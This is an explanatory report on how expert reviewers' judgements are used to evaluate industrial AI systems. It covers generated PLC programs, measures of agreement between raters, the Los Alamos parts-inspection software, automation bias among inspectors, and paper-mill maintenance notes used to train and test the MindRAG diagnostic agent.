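# Using Expert Reviewers' Judgements in the Automated Evaluation of Industrial AI

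## What expert reviewers add to automated evaluation

Evaluating an AI system means running it on examples and judging its outputs. In factories and engineering offices, software does most of this judging. It compares an inspection model's outputs with stored labels, or runs a generated program through a set of tests, and reports an accuracy or a pass rate. A score that software computes without a person is an *automated metric*. It takes little enough time and effort to compute that it can be repeated after every change to the model. An *expert reviewer* is a person with working knowledge of the task, such as an inspector, a maintenance analyst or a control engineer, who judges the system's outputs. Evaluation guides recommend expert reviewers even though they are slow and expensive and disagree with one another. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang et al., 2025) lists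 domain expertise as one of the four things an evaluation needs, along with the model, the test data and computing power. NIST's *Measure*, part of the US standards institute's playbook for managing AI risk, advises organisations to check measured results against the views of domain experts.

### A program that compiles and still fails

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is the industrial computer that runs a conveyor or a robot cell. It works in short cycles called scans, in which it reads the sensors, runs its program, and sets the motors and valves. Language models can now write these programs from plain-language descriptions. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests such programs against a simulated plant. Its opening example is a program for picking up a workpiece, which tells the gripper to close, waits for a fixed time, and tells the lift to rise. The code is valid and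 the commands come in the intended order. But if the gripper takes longer than the wait to grip the part, which it may do while still within its specified range, the lift goes up empty.

A compiler checks whether code is well formed, but code that compiles can still make the plant go wrong. In one workflow that Kim and colleagues tested, programs that had compiled failed the task, broke a safety rule or did both in 179 of 452 simulated cases.

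Better automated checks narrow the gap, but they can only catch errors in the outputs and at the moments that somebody chose to compare. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of generated programs with those of a reference program after every scan. Of 9,632 attempts, 84% compiled and 72% matched the reference throughout. One of the failures was a shift register, a row of stored bits in which each bit takes its neighbour's value on a signal. The program compiled and finished with the right outputs, but its outputs were wrong for two scans in the middle. Checking only the last scan would have missed 98 of the 157 behavioural failures that Chen and colleagues examined closely.

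An automated check can also contain the same mistake as the program it checks. Another program in *PLCWorld* had to hand a part over to a receiver. A sensor signal turns on once the receiver has the part, but the program interpreted the signal to mean that the receiver was ready and waited for it before opening the gripper. Since the signal could come only after the release, the gripper stayed shut for all 1,600 scans in each of three test conditions. This program had passed a formal check, in which software verifies that code satisfies a list of stated properties. The workflow that generated the program had also generated the properties, and they contained the same misreading of the sensor.

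The simulation detected that error, but somebody who understood the handover had first specified that receipt follows release. Kim and colleagues built their 100 tasks from industrial programs and engineering documents, then asked four practitioners to review every task description, and revised 18 descriptions as a result. One left it unclear whether a job was complete before the packages had physically arrived. Another seemed to require the machine's axes to return in a fixed order, so a test based on that wording would have failed good programs that used other, equally safe orders.

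Automated comparisons sometimes flag acceptable output as wrong. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the engineering company ABB that turns written plant requirements into control diagrams. Scripts compared the generated diagrams with an expert-reviewed baseline and flagged several components as mismatches. On inspection, most of these were legitimate readings of an incomplete or ambiguous requirement. Elsewhere, the tool had routed a valve's feedback signal back to a controller, and the experts judged that connection wrong. Both kinds of result differed from the baseline, and telling the harmless differences from the fault took knowledge of the process. Koziolek and colleagues put the syntax check at about five minutes per diagram and the review of its meaning, which requires that knowledge, at a median of 42.8 minutes.

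An automated metric can check whether a program builds, whether a value equals a stored value, and whether a stated rule held during a test. Someone who knows the process has to judge what a sensor reading means, whether the stated rules are the right ones, and whether an unexpected solution is acceptable. Some of these judgements can later be automated. Once an engineer has explained the handover signal, for example, a test can check for it.

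### Approving an action and evaluating a system

People who work with industrial AI often judge its output in a role other than evaluation, and the two are easily confused. For example, an operator may have to approve an AI system's recommendation before the plant acts on it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued jointly with the US agency CISA and other partners, calls for this "human-in-the-loop" approval wherever AI interacts with critical equipment. Under this guidance, recommendations go through the plant's existing procedure for changes, and an AI system that alters control logic needs points at which a person can intervene. The guidance covers testing and evaluation under a separate heading, and says this work should begin on equipment set aside for tests.

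An operator has to decide whether a particular action is safe now, while an evaluator wants to know how often the system is right, on which kinds of case it fails, and whether the new version is better than the old one. Operators' approvals are a poor substitute for an evaluation because a defect that the system missed never comes up for approval, and an operator in a hurry may approve recommendations that a careful reader would reject. An evaluation needs a deliberately chosen sample that includes outputs nobody had reason to question.

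Supervising an AI system and evaluating it can overlap. NIST suggests that organisations count how often people override an AI system and use the results to improve it. *Spec2Control* includes both roles. A control engineer supervises the generation and steps in when the tool reports low confidence, and experts helped evaluate the tool by verifying the baseline diagrams. From here on, this report discusses evaluation.

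Using expert judgements in automated evaluation involves recording them, checking how reliable they are, combining them with automated metrics, and using them to change the model. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, covers the first three steps in ordinary software engineering. METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, to review 296 code changes written by AI models released in 2024 and 2025. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. They recorded their judgements on a form with a decision (accept or request changes), a reason from a short list, an estimate of progress, a confidence rating and a written comment.

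To check the maintainers' reliability, METR mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR scaled its results to allow for noise in expert judgement. It counted every change that failed the automated tests as a rejection and sent only the others to the maintainers. The maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, though the AI models, unlike a human contributor, had no chance to revise their work after comments.

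METR did not do the fourth job, but its form shows what that job would require. "Code quality" and "breaks other code" call for different repairs, and a pass rate doesn't record either problem. Sometimes the metric needs to change, as with the 18 task descriptions in *PLCWorld*.

### The forms a judgement takes

Suppose a chatbot for maintenance technicians correctly attributes a pump's vibration to a worn bearing, but its steps for replacing the bearing leave out isolating the motor from its power supply. A reviewer can record this in several ways.

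The quickest judgement a reviewer can give is a label, such as "fail". On a production line, the label is often a *disposition*, the final decision to accept, reject or repair a part. Labels are easy to count and compare with an automated metric, but they don't record the reviewer's reasons or how far the work was from acceptable. In METR's data, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes but rated about 85% of them as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so much of the apparent disagreement was about changes near the threshold.

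A score, such as 3 out of 5, shows how good an answer is. But it combines a correct diagnosis and a dangerous omission into one number, and one reviewer may give a 3 where another would give a 4. The usual remedy is a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that describes what earns each score, so that diagnosis and safety are scored separately.

When reviewers give a preference, they say only which of two answers is better. They don't need a shared scale, so they can't disagree about what counts as a 3 or a 4. But a preference doesn't show whether the better answer is acceptable, since both answers may leave the motor live.

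Reviewers can mark where a fault is, for example by outlining a scratch in a photograph or underlining a faulty sentence. Marked regions are valuable for training a model to find such faults, but they do not explain what is wrong. They also work poorly for omissions, because a reviewer cannot underline a missing step.

The last kind of judgement is the *critique*, a written comment on what is good or wrong in an output. For example, "Right cause, but isolate the motor first" includes both the reason for the judgement and the remedy. Critiques take longer to write, and someone has to sort them into categories before they can be turned into numbers. A form like METR's, with a decision and a comment for each case, has some of the benefits of both.

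### Measuring agreement

Expert time is scarce, so teams increasingly use an *automated judge* for part of the reviewing. This is a language model instructed to score another AI system's outputs, often with a rubric. Its scores are useful to the extent that they agree with the scores experts would have given. *Judge alignment* means changing the judge's instructions, examples or scores to improve that agreement. The final measurement then needs a *held-out set* of examples that the team has not used for any tuning or correction, because a judge adjusted to agree with the experts on one batch of answers will look better on that batch than on the next.

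It also matters which experts an automated judge agrees with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases and with the majority of experts in 51%. It makes sense to check how much the experts agree with each other before using their judgements as the standard for an automated judge.

The plainest measure is the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters them when one verdict is common. Take a constructed example, in which an automated judge and an expert each pass or fail the same 200 answers from a maintenance assistant:

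| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

They agree on 160 + 16 = 176 answers, or 88%. But the judge passes 90% of all answers and the expert 82%, so they would often agree even if neither had read a word. Two raters handing out verdicts at random at those rates would both pass 0.90 × 0.82 = 73.8% of the answers and both fail 0.10 × 0.18 = 1.8%, which makes 75.6% agreement by chance. *Kappa*, in full Cohen's kappa, is the share of the remaining distance that the raters actually cover:

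kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed all 200 answers without reading them would agree with this expert 82% of the time and have a kappa of 0. The drop from 88% agreement to a kappa of 0.51 is not unusual. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports gaps of 34 to 41 points between the two measures for all 21 automated judges it covers on one common test of chatbots.

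For a plant, the most telling figure in the table is that the judge caught only 16 of the 36 answers the expert failed. Kappa doesn't show this because it treats both kinds of disagreement alike. If the 20 and the 4 were swapped, making the judge too strict instead of too lenient, kappa would still be 0.51, but the judge would catch 16 of the 20 answers the expert failed. The judge's leniency also raises its pass rate eight points above the expert's, but a small expert sample can correct this error.

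Kappa can also be close to zero despite high agreement when failures are very rare. If the judge and the expert each fail four answers out of 200, and never the same ones, they agree on 96% of the answers but kappa is about −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, reports similar values for rare violations. When there are many categories, kappa can be high even if agreement is lower. Two annotators who sorted 40 faulty programs into eight categories for Chen and colleagues agreed on 33, or 82.5%, which is less than the judge and the expert in the table. Their kappa was still 0.78, because they would seldom have agreed by chance.

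Basic kappa requires two raters who have both judged every item, which real review panels often don't have. It also treats a 4 against a 5 as the same size of disagreement as a 1 against a 5. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows any number of raters and missing ratings, and on an ordered scale it can give small differences less weight than large ones. Its values are interpreted much like kappa's.

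Agreement on numerical scores can also be measured with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rated. If several reviewers score the same answers, and differences between the answers account for a variance of 0.9 while differences between reviewers and plain inconsistency account for 0.3, the ICC is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. A low value may mean that the reviewers were careless, or that the answers were about equally good and there was little real difference to detect. Some versions of the ICC are lower when one reviewer always scores a point below the rest, while others are unaffected by a constant offset. The offset is harmless if the scores serve only to rank answers, but if a plant uses only answers that score 4 or more, the offset can affect which ones reach the technician.

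## How Los Alamos records what its parts inspectors see

To compute kappa or any other measure of agreement, a team needs the experts' judgements recorded in enough detail to compare. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in New Mexico, makes specialised metal parts in small numbers, and its inspectors check photographs of them for flaws. Under the old routine, an inspector opened each photograph in an image viewer, judged it by eye, and typed the defects and an accept or reject decision into a spreadsheet. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026) describes what this routine lost and the software the laboratory has begun to use instead.

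A spreadsheet row might read "image 57, scratch, reject". It doesn't show where the scratch was on the part or why it was bad enough to reject. If two inspectors rejected image 57, nobody could tell whether they had seen the same flaw. A trainee couldn't look up what an experienced colleague had noticed, and a row without a location is of little use for teaching a model what a scratch looks like.

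### What the new software records

The new software has three components. Inspectors view and mark photographs in AnnoMate. MicroSentryAI runs an *anomaly detector*, a model that learns what normal parts look like and flags whatever differs. A validation module compares one set of marks with another.

An inspector opens a folder of photographs and loads a trained detector, which processes them all in the background. The inspector can then lay a *heatmap* over a photograph, a layer of colour that is hottest where the detector rates the part least normal. According to the *MicroSentryAI Guide*, a slider sets how hot an area must be before the software draws a dashed outline around it. A separate image model, Meta's Segment Anything 2, can tighten a rough region to the visible edge of the defect. The inspector accepts the proposed outline, rejects it, or drags its corners to fit the defect,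 and can also outline by hand anything the detector missed.

Accepting an outline records that there is a flaw at that spot. The inspector marks the whole part as accepted or rejected in a separate step, because a part with a visible flaw may still be within tolerance. AnnoMate stores the outlines, notes and decision together. The laboratory plans to retrain its detectors on these finished inspections, and trainees can compare their own decisions with cases that experts have reviewed. When Szklarzewski and colleagues wrote, inspectors had only started testing the software in operation, and nobody had formally measured its effect on inspection time, on consistency between inspectors or on training.

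The *AnnoMate User Guide* lists what the software exports for each photograph. That covers most of what an inspection record needs, but evaluating the detector and the inspectors takes a few more fields:

| Field | What it is for | In AnnoMate's listed exports |
|---|---|---|
| Image name | Matching several judgements of one part | Yes |
| Inspector | Comparing inspectors with one another | Yes |
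| Outline of each defect | Checking whether two people saw the same flaw | Yes |
| Defect class, such as gouge or nick | Finding which flaws people or models miss | Yes |
| Note | Keeping the reason for the decision | Yes |
| Disposition | Counting accepted and rejected parts | Yes |
| Date and time | Noticing when standards drift | No |
| Detector version and threshold | Reproducing what the inspector saw | No |
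| The detector's original outline, and whether the inspector accepted, redrew or rejected it | Counting the detector's errors | No |
| The inspector's verdict before seeing the heatmap | Measuring the detector's influence | No |

The detector's original outline is easy to lose because, when an inspector accepts a proposal, the software converts it into an ordinary AnnoMate outline, like one drawn by hand. The software marks a photograph as "reviewed" with a green dot once it has any one of an outline, an inspector's name, a note or a decision. A team that counted green dots would include parts that nobody had yet accepted or rejected.

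Stored outlines let software measure how well two judgements agree on where a defect is. The validation module computes *intersection over union*, the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one. If an inspector and a detector each outline 100 pixels and 60 of them overlap, the result is 60 / 140, or about 0.43. Two experts may agree that a nick is there but draw its edge differently, so the module also reports the distance between the centres of the outlines.

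### Nineteen detectors on the same parts

Szklarzewski and colleagues tested 19 anomaly detectors on BowTie, the laboratory's set of photographs of reflective metal parts. They left out one tray whose photographs didn't match the others in colour and zoom, leaving 1,224 photographs, 94 of them with defects. The study groups these into three colour profiles, CP1, CP2 and CP3. For each profile, the researchers trained each detector on about 300 photographs of normal parts, used some of the remaining photographs to set its threshold, and tested it on the rest.

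They scored the detectors by *macro F1*. The F1 score for defects combines the share of defective parts that the detector caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. Macro F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for normal parts. The CP2 test set had 39 normal parts and 10 defective ones, so a detector that called every part normal would be right 80% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

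The rankings varied greatly between profiles. EfficientAD came first on CP1 and CP2 but eighth on CP3. PatchCore, which compares small patches of a photograph with stored patches from normal parts, came first on CP3 with 0.820 and fourteenth on CP2 with 0.500. CFlow came second on CP1 and last on CP2. Converting the photographs to greyscale lowered CFlow's score by 0.44 on CP1 and raised it by 0.56 on CP2.

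Colour may not be the only reason for these changes. All 13 chips were in CP2 and all 17 voids were in CP3, so a detector that is good at finding voids would have an advantage on CP3 whatever the colour. Either way, a laboratory that chose its detector by the results on one profile could get poor results on the next batch of parts.

The scores also don't measure whether a detector located the defect, which matters to inspectors. BowTie didn't yet have expert outlines of its defects, so the researchers could measure only whether a detector flagged the right photographs. A detector could get credit for flagging a scratched part even if its heatmap was hottest on a harmless reflection.

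### Sending suspect labels to an expert

Detectors that work in quite different ways all fell short of the scores they usually reach on cleaner public test sets, which led Szklarzewski and colleagues to question the training photographs. If an inspector misses a faint flaw and the photograph goes into training labelled as normal, the detector learns to treat that kind of flaw as normal.

They looked for such photographs with a *consensus audit*. Each detector was run on the photographs it had been trained on, all labelled "normal". If six or more of the 19 detectors flagged a photograph, the researchers listed it for expert review. They had sorted the detectors into five families by method, and the largest has five members, so six votes must come from at least two families. The researchers use the votes only to choose which photographs an expert should look at first, and don't change any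 labels based on them.

The researchers then removed the flagged photographs, trained the detectors again, and reported results for ten of them. Five of the ten show how mixed the results were:

| Detector | CP1, before → after | CP2, before → after | CP3, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.817 → 0.798 | 0.500 → 0.764 | 0.820 → 0.723 |
| DRAEM | 0.719 → 0.689 | 0.657 → 0.852 | 0.686 → 0.360 |
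| CFlow | 0.863 → 0.852 | 0.170 → 0.531 | 0.721 → 0.309 |
| Dinomaly | 0.861 → 0.956 | 0.712 → 0.735 | 0.744 → 0.849 |
| EfficientAD | 0.872 → 0.884 | 0.760 → 0.744 | 0.716 → 0.684 |

Eight of the ten detectors improved on CP2, but seven got worse on CP3. These ten scored best on CP1 after the removal, so the selection favours detectors that the removal helped on CP1.

The test sets were small, with 55 photographs for CP1, 49 for CP2 and 58 for CP3. Suppose a detector catches seven of the ten defective parts in CP2 and raises three false alarms. Its macro F1 is 0.81, and missing one more defect would lower it to 0.77. Many of the smaller changes in the table could therefore come from one or two photographs. PatchCore's gain on CP2 is too large for that, but the audit may not be the cause. PatchCore gained slightly more on CP2, 0.271 against 0.264, when the researchers kept every training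 photograph and gave it larger images.

The losses on CP3 may have come from removing photographs of sound parts. Detectors may flag a photograph because it shows a missed defect, but also because a sound part caught the light in an unusual way. Removing missed defects should help, but removing sound parts takes away examples of normal variation, and the detector may then raise false alarms on similar parts. An expert could tell the two apart, but the researchers removed every flagged photograph without expert review, so their results test the votes as a signal, not the value of the experts. To measure that value, the laboratory could have experts sort the flagged photographs, remove only those that show missed defects, and compare the result with removing all the flagged photographs and with removing the same number at random.

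### Testing the inspectors

The quality of the labels in BowTie depends on the people who made them. Factories already have a way to test inspectors' judgements, called *attribute agreement analysis*. Several inspectors judge the same parts at least twice, in a different order each time and without seeing earlier verdicts. ISO's *Selected illustrations of attribute agreement analysis* (2010) covers how well each inspector agrees with their own earlier verdicts, with the other inspectors, and with a reference standard, which is the correct verdict for each part as far as it is known.

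In a constructed example, inspectors A and B each judge 40 photographs twice, and the reference lists ten of the parts as defective. Under OriginLab's *Algorithm for Attribute Agreement Analysis*, a part counts as a match only if every verdict in the comparison agrees.

| Comparison | What counts as a match | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with herself | A's two verdicts agree | 38 of 40 | 95% |
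| B with himself | B's two verdicts agree | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| A with the reference | Both of A's verdicts are correct | 34 of 40 | 85% |
| B with the reference | Both of B's verdicts are correct | 33 of 40 | 82.5% |
| A with B | All four verdicts agree | 34 of 40 | 85% |
| Both with the reference | All four verdicts are correct | 31 of 40 | 77.5% |

A and B gave the same verdict all four times on 34 photographs, but that verdict was correct for only 31. Suppose the other three photographs show faint flaws that both inspectors passed every time. Then both consistently miss three of the ten defects, and comparing their verdicts would never reveal it. Minitab's *Example of Attribute Agreement Analysis* also warns that consistent ratings are not necessarily correct. Photographs like these would enter a detector's training set labelled as normal, which is the kind of mistake the consensus audit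 looks for.

These comparisons also help a factory decide what to fix. B changed his mind about four photographs, so he may need better lighting or a clearer limit for borderline flaws. Two inspectors who are each consistent but disagree probably apply different standards and should settle on one. These studies usually report kappa alongside the raw percentages.

The reference can be wrong too. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, ran experiments on how people check inspection results from materials such as welds. In one, trainees checked an earlier inspector's report in which Bertović had planted nine errors, and a later analysis found that the report contained 13. Bertović points out that cutting up a component is the only way to be sure how many defects it has. Most references are the considered opinion of the best available experts, perhaps aided by a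 more precise instrument.

Los Alamos could use the same method to fill one of the gaps in its evidence by testing whether the new software makes its inspectors more consistent. The inspectors would judge one set of photographs with the old spreadsheet routine and a comparable set with the software, and Los Alamos would compare how closely they agreed on each set. But they might also agree more because they all follow the same heatmap, so the test would need reference judgements that experts made without the heatmap.

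### Whether inspectors should see the heatmap first

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it. In the new software, inspectors can see the detector's heatmap before forming an opinion of the part. They might then pass a part with a flaw they would have found on their own, because the heatmap doesn't show it.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested this kind of error with pictures of circuit boards. Some of the 42 students searched the boards alone. Others saw marks that a robot had supposedly made during an earlier inspection. The robot's marks were correct for the first 240 pictures, but it missed five defects in the last 80. Students working alone found 4.2 of these five on average, and students who saw the robot's marks found 3.3. The two groups spent about the same time on each board and looked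 at about the same area, so timing the inspectors would not have exposed the problem. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked at the defects without paying full attention.

Bertović's experiment used people closer to the trade, 68 trainees in materials testing. They checked inspection reports on a weld, believing that an automated system had produced the reports. The reports missed three defects, gave two wrong sizes and raised two false alarms. On average the trainees left more than half of these seven errors uncorrected, and every trainee accepted at least one. Those who zoomed in on fewer of the suspect spots accepted more errors. No group worked without the reports, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the mistakes the trainees would have made anyway.

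Experience makes reviewers less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion, but it doesn't prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The suggestions came from a simulated AI system that was wrong on 12 of the last 40 cases, so the effect may not be the same size in a real clinic, let alone a factory.

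The best evidence in favour of heatmaps comes from a Siemens factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers there to check photographs of electronic products. All the workers saw a quality score from an AI system, and in one of the experiment's two conditions they also saw a heatmap. Workers with the heatmap overruled 96.9% of the system's wrong predictions, against 86.4% for workers with only the score. They also followed its correct predictions more often, and took no longer. Because no group worked without AI or judged the products before seeing its output, the experiment shows that a heatmap is better than a score alone, but not whether inspectors should see either one before making their own judgement. In a second experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists with heatmaps overruled slightly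 fewer of the wrong predictions than those without, 50.8% against 57.7%.

A heatmap probably helps inspectors more with false alarms than with missed defects. If it is hot over a speck of dust, the inspector can look at that spot and see that the part is fine. But when the detector misses a crack, the heatmap gives the inspector no particular place to check. The robot's only errors in the circuit board experiment were missed defects, which are usually the more serious error for a safety-critical part.

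One remedy is a blind first judgement, in which the inspector records a verdict before seeing the detector's output. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty, with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice misled participants more when they saw it before making their own judgement. They were members of the public judging invented legal cases, so the study supports the idea but doesn't show how well it would work in inspection.

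Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search noisy images for a hidden letter, a task that imitates reading mammograms. When two people searched the same images without seeing each other's marks, they together found 6.4 of every nine targets, compared with 3.6 for people working alone. In a second experiment, the second searcher saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The second searchers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first searchers. They found somewhat fewer of the unmarked targets, though the difference could have been due to chance. They also raised far fewer false alarms.

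These results suggest having inspectors first mark the photograph and record a verdict with the heatmap off, then switch it on and record any change as a second verdict. MicroSentryAI already lets inspectors turn the heatmap on and off, so Los Alamos would mainly need somewhere to store both verdicts.

The blind verdict matters even more when the inspectors' marks are used to evaluate the detector. If an inspector accepts the detector's outline unchanged and that outline becomes the reference, the detector's intersection over union is 1, however badly it traced the flaw. If the inspector passes a defect because the heatmap showed nothing, the photograph is labelled normal in the next round of training.

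Judging every part twice would slow production, but a random sample of flagged and unflagged parts is enough for an evaluation. For each sampled part whose verdict changed, an expert who has not seen the detector's heatmap can decide which verdict was right. The laboratory could then count how many mistakes the heatmap led inspectors to correct and how many new ones it led them to make, for example 12 corrected and three new.

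## How Swedish paper mills use analysts' maintenance notes

Inspectors at Los Alamos can record each flaw and decision in the new software. Maintenance analysts in paper mills also record what they find, but in short free-text notes for colleagues who know the machines. They write these notes to get machines repaired, not to evaluate an AI system. Since 2020, researchers at Luleå University of Technology in northern Sweden have worked with two mills and the bearing manufacturer SKF to train and test AI systems on such notes.

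### From vibration to note

The mills make kraftliner, the strong paper on the outside of cardboard boxes. Each paper machine is about 80 metres long, and presses, dries and winds the paper on rows of rollers and heated cylinders. These turn in bearings, and a bearing that fails without warning can stop the whole machine. *Condition monitoring* means measuring a machine while it runs, so analysts can find faults early enough to plan a repair. Vibration sensors on the rollers, dryers, motors and gearboxes normally store a 6.4-second recording four times a day.

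A damaged bearing leaves a pattern in the machine's vibration. If the outer ring has a pit, each ball knocks against it as it passes. The rate of these knocks depends on the bearing's dimensions and the shaft's speed, and analysts call it the ball-pass frequency of the outer ring (BPFO). Software converts each vibration recording into a *spectrum*, which shows the strength of the vibration at each frequency. The knocking appears as a peak at the BPFO.

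When a measurement crosses a threshold that analysts have set, the monitoring software raises an alarm. An analyst then studies the recordings, decides whether there is a fault, and may write a note or order a repair. In *Technical Language Supervision for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis in Process Industry*, Löwenmark, Taal and colleagues (2021) report around 5,000 alarms per analyst a year. At most 20% of these point to a fault in a machine component, and the rest come from problems in the signal. According to SKF's *Condition Monitoring with AI at Your Elbow*, analysts may spend several hours a day sorting through false alarms and bad data.

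The notes on one drying cylinder are typical. Four months after a bearing fault first showed in the signal, an analyst noted a low level of BPFO. At ten months the peaks had grown, and the analyst noted an order for repair. The last note, at twelve months, recorded a new bearing and low levels again. At four a day, the sensor would have made more than 1,400 recordings in those twelve months.

### Why a note is a weak label

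Researchers usually get labelled recordings by damaging bearings on purpose in a laboratory, or by running them under heavy loads until they fail. Detectors trained on such recordings tend to do poorly in a mill, where faults develop differently and neighbouring machines add their own vibration. Data from real operation often have no labels, as with the offshore field in *Grounded Well-Condition Anomaly Detection on the Volve Field* (2026). Analysts' notes, where they exist, are often the closest thing a plant has to labels.

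Löwenmark and colleagues describe three ways in which such labels fall short. They are incomplete because analysts don't write notes about unnoticed faults or machines that are running well, so a missing note can mean either. They are inexact because a note has one date and applies to a whole component, while the fault may last for months and show in the signal from only one of several sensors. Some are also inaccurate because analysts make mistakes, more often about a fault's severity than its type.

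Analysts may also watch a weak signal for a while before they write a note. Löwenmark, Taal and colleagues (2023), in *Labelling of Annotated Condition Monitoring Data Through Technical Language Processing*, suspect that some notes were written days after the repair. The recordings just before such a note would come from a healthy machine. Some faults are also intermittent. A damaged cable, for example, can distort one recording but not the next.

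The wording varies too. One analyst wrote "Sensor broken ??", and another wrote that a bearing fault seemed to have levelled off, so it was probably just a matter of waiting. Many notes consist largely of abbreviations that rarely or never appear in the training data of ordinary language models. In *Processing of Condition Monitoring Annotations with BERT and Technical Language Substitution*, Löwenmark, Taal and colleagues therefore replaced technical terms with everyday words before a language model processed the notes.

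### Training a detector on the wording

The 2021 study introduced a way to learn from the notes without first sorting them into categories. It used six months of data from the two mills, with 109 notes, of which only 43 were different from one another. Löwenmark and colleagues adapted a method that OpenAI had used to match photographs with captions. It places notes and recordings in a shared numerical space, where a recording should end up close to words that describe it:

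1. The researchers attached each note to every recording of the same component from the ten days before and after it. This turned 109 notes into 21,090 pairs of a recording and a note.
2. Software converted each recording into a spectrum of 3,200 numbers, one for each narrow band of frequencies up to 500 Hz.
3. A Swedish language model converted each note into 768 numbers, chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.
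4. Two small neural networks, one for spectra and one for notes, reduced each of these lists to 64 numbers.
5. Training adjusted the two networks so that a recording's 64 numbers matched those of its own note better than those of other notes.

The *dot product* measures how well a note and a recording match. It multiplies the numbers in the same position and adds up the results. In a constructed example with two numbers instead of 64, a note about a bearing fault becomes (0.8, 0.6) and a recording becomes (0.9, 0.5), so their dot product is 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02. For another recording at (−0.4, 0.7), it is only −0.32 + 0.42 = 0.10, so the first recording is the better match.

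Once the model is trained, an analyst can type a phrase to retrieve the recordings that match it best, or check which of several phrases fits a new recording. The researchers tried five phrases. "BPFO low levels" retrieved spectra with signs of bearing faults, and "Replace sensor" retrieved spectra with the distortion typical of bad sensors and cables. "Breakdown" was rare in the notes and has no single pattern in the signal, so the researchers expected little from it. But an analyst recognised signs of looseness in the retrieved spectra, and looseness had caused that breakdown.

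These results are a demonstration, because the mills had no labelled test set for computing an error rate. The search also covered recordings the researchers had used in training. One of the few recordings they examined closely showed a bearing fault but also matched the phrases about cables and sensors. They suspected that some recordings with cable notes contained early bearing faults that nobody had written down.

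The 2023 study did measure accuracy. Löwenmark and colleagues grouped the notes by wording into six clusters, such as "replaced bearing", and trained a classifier to predict the cluster from sets of recordings. Its F1 score was 50.7%. Many of its errors confused a fault with the repair of that fault. When the researchers merged the clusters into two groups, bearing faults and sensor or cable faults, the score rose to 92.6%. Training on recordings from the five days before a note worked better than going back ten days or including recordings made after the note.

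The test recordings came from the last day before each note. The classifier had trained on the same notes, so it was tested on the same components it had trained on. Each component has its own background vibration, so a classifier could learn to recognise a particular roller and associate it with its note without learning what the fault looks like.

### MindRAG and its evaluation

*Retrieval-augmented generation* means finding relevant records and giving them to a language model to use in its answer. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MindRAG, a system that applies this method to vibration data. For each new recording, MindRAG finds the most similar past recordings and their notes.

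The researchers first tested the search without a language model. A simple rule looked for keywords in the notes of the ten most similar recordings and took a weighted vote among five categories of fault or repair. It chose the right category for 82% of cases when the search could return other recordings of the same component, and for 36% when it could not. Most of the apparent accuracy therefore came from recognising the component, which casts doubt on the 92.6% in the earlier study. Other researchers would struggle to repeat this check on the data the team released from the two mills. The catalogue entry, *Dataset with condition monitoring vibration data annotated with technical language*, explains that the data do not identify the sensor or machine part behind each recording.

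In the full system, a language-model agent replaces the keyword rule. It receives the five most similar recordings from other components, their notes, and the number of days between each recording and its note. The timing matters because a recording made ten days before "bearing replaced" probably contains a fault, while one made ten days after probably doesn't. The agent started up to 50 days before a real note, which it could not see, and moved forward through the recordings. At each step it could request more data or stop and raise an alarm with a diagnosis. If it reached the date of the note without raising an alarm, it still had to give a diagnosis.

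An automated judge then compared each diagnosis with the analyst's note. Of 130 diagnoses, it marked 72 correct, 20 partly correct and 38 wrong. Löwenmark and colleagues report an accuracy of 71%, which counts the partly correct answers as correct. Counting them as wrong gives 55%, and the study's own stricter figure of 65% excludes them from the total. The agent raised an alarm in 77 cases, and its diagnosis was right in 75% of these, compared with 67% of those where it ran out of data and had to answer.

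An analyst helped check the first ten cases against the mill's monitoring system. The judge had marked eight of the ten at least partly correct. The two it marked wrong concerned rollers the mill had replaced on a regular schedule. The agent had found nothing critical in the recordings, only a possible minor sensor problem. The analyst considered this correct, because no sign of a fault precedes a routine replacement. The judge had only the note, which gave the date of the replacement but not the reason.

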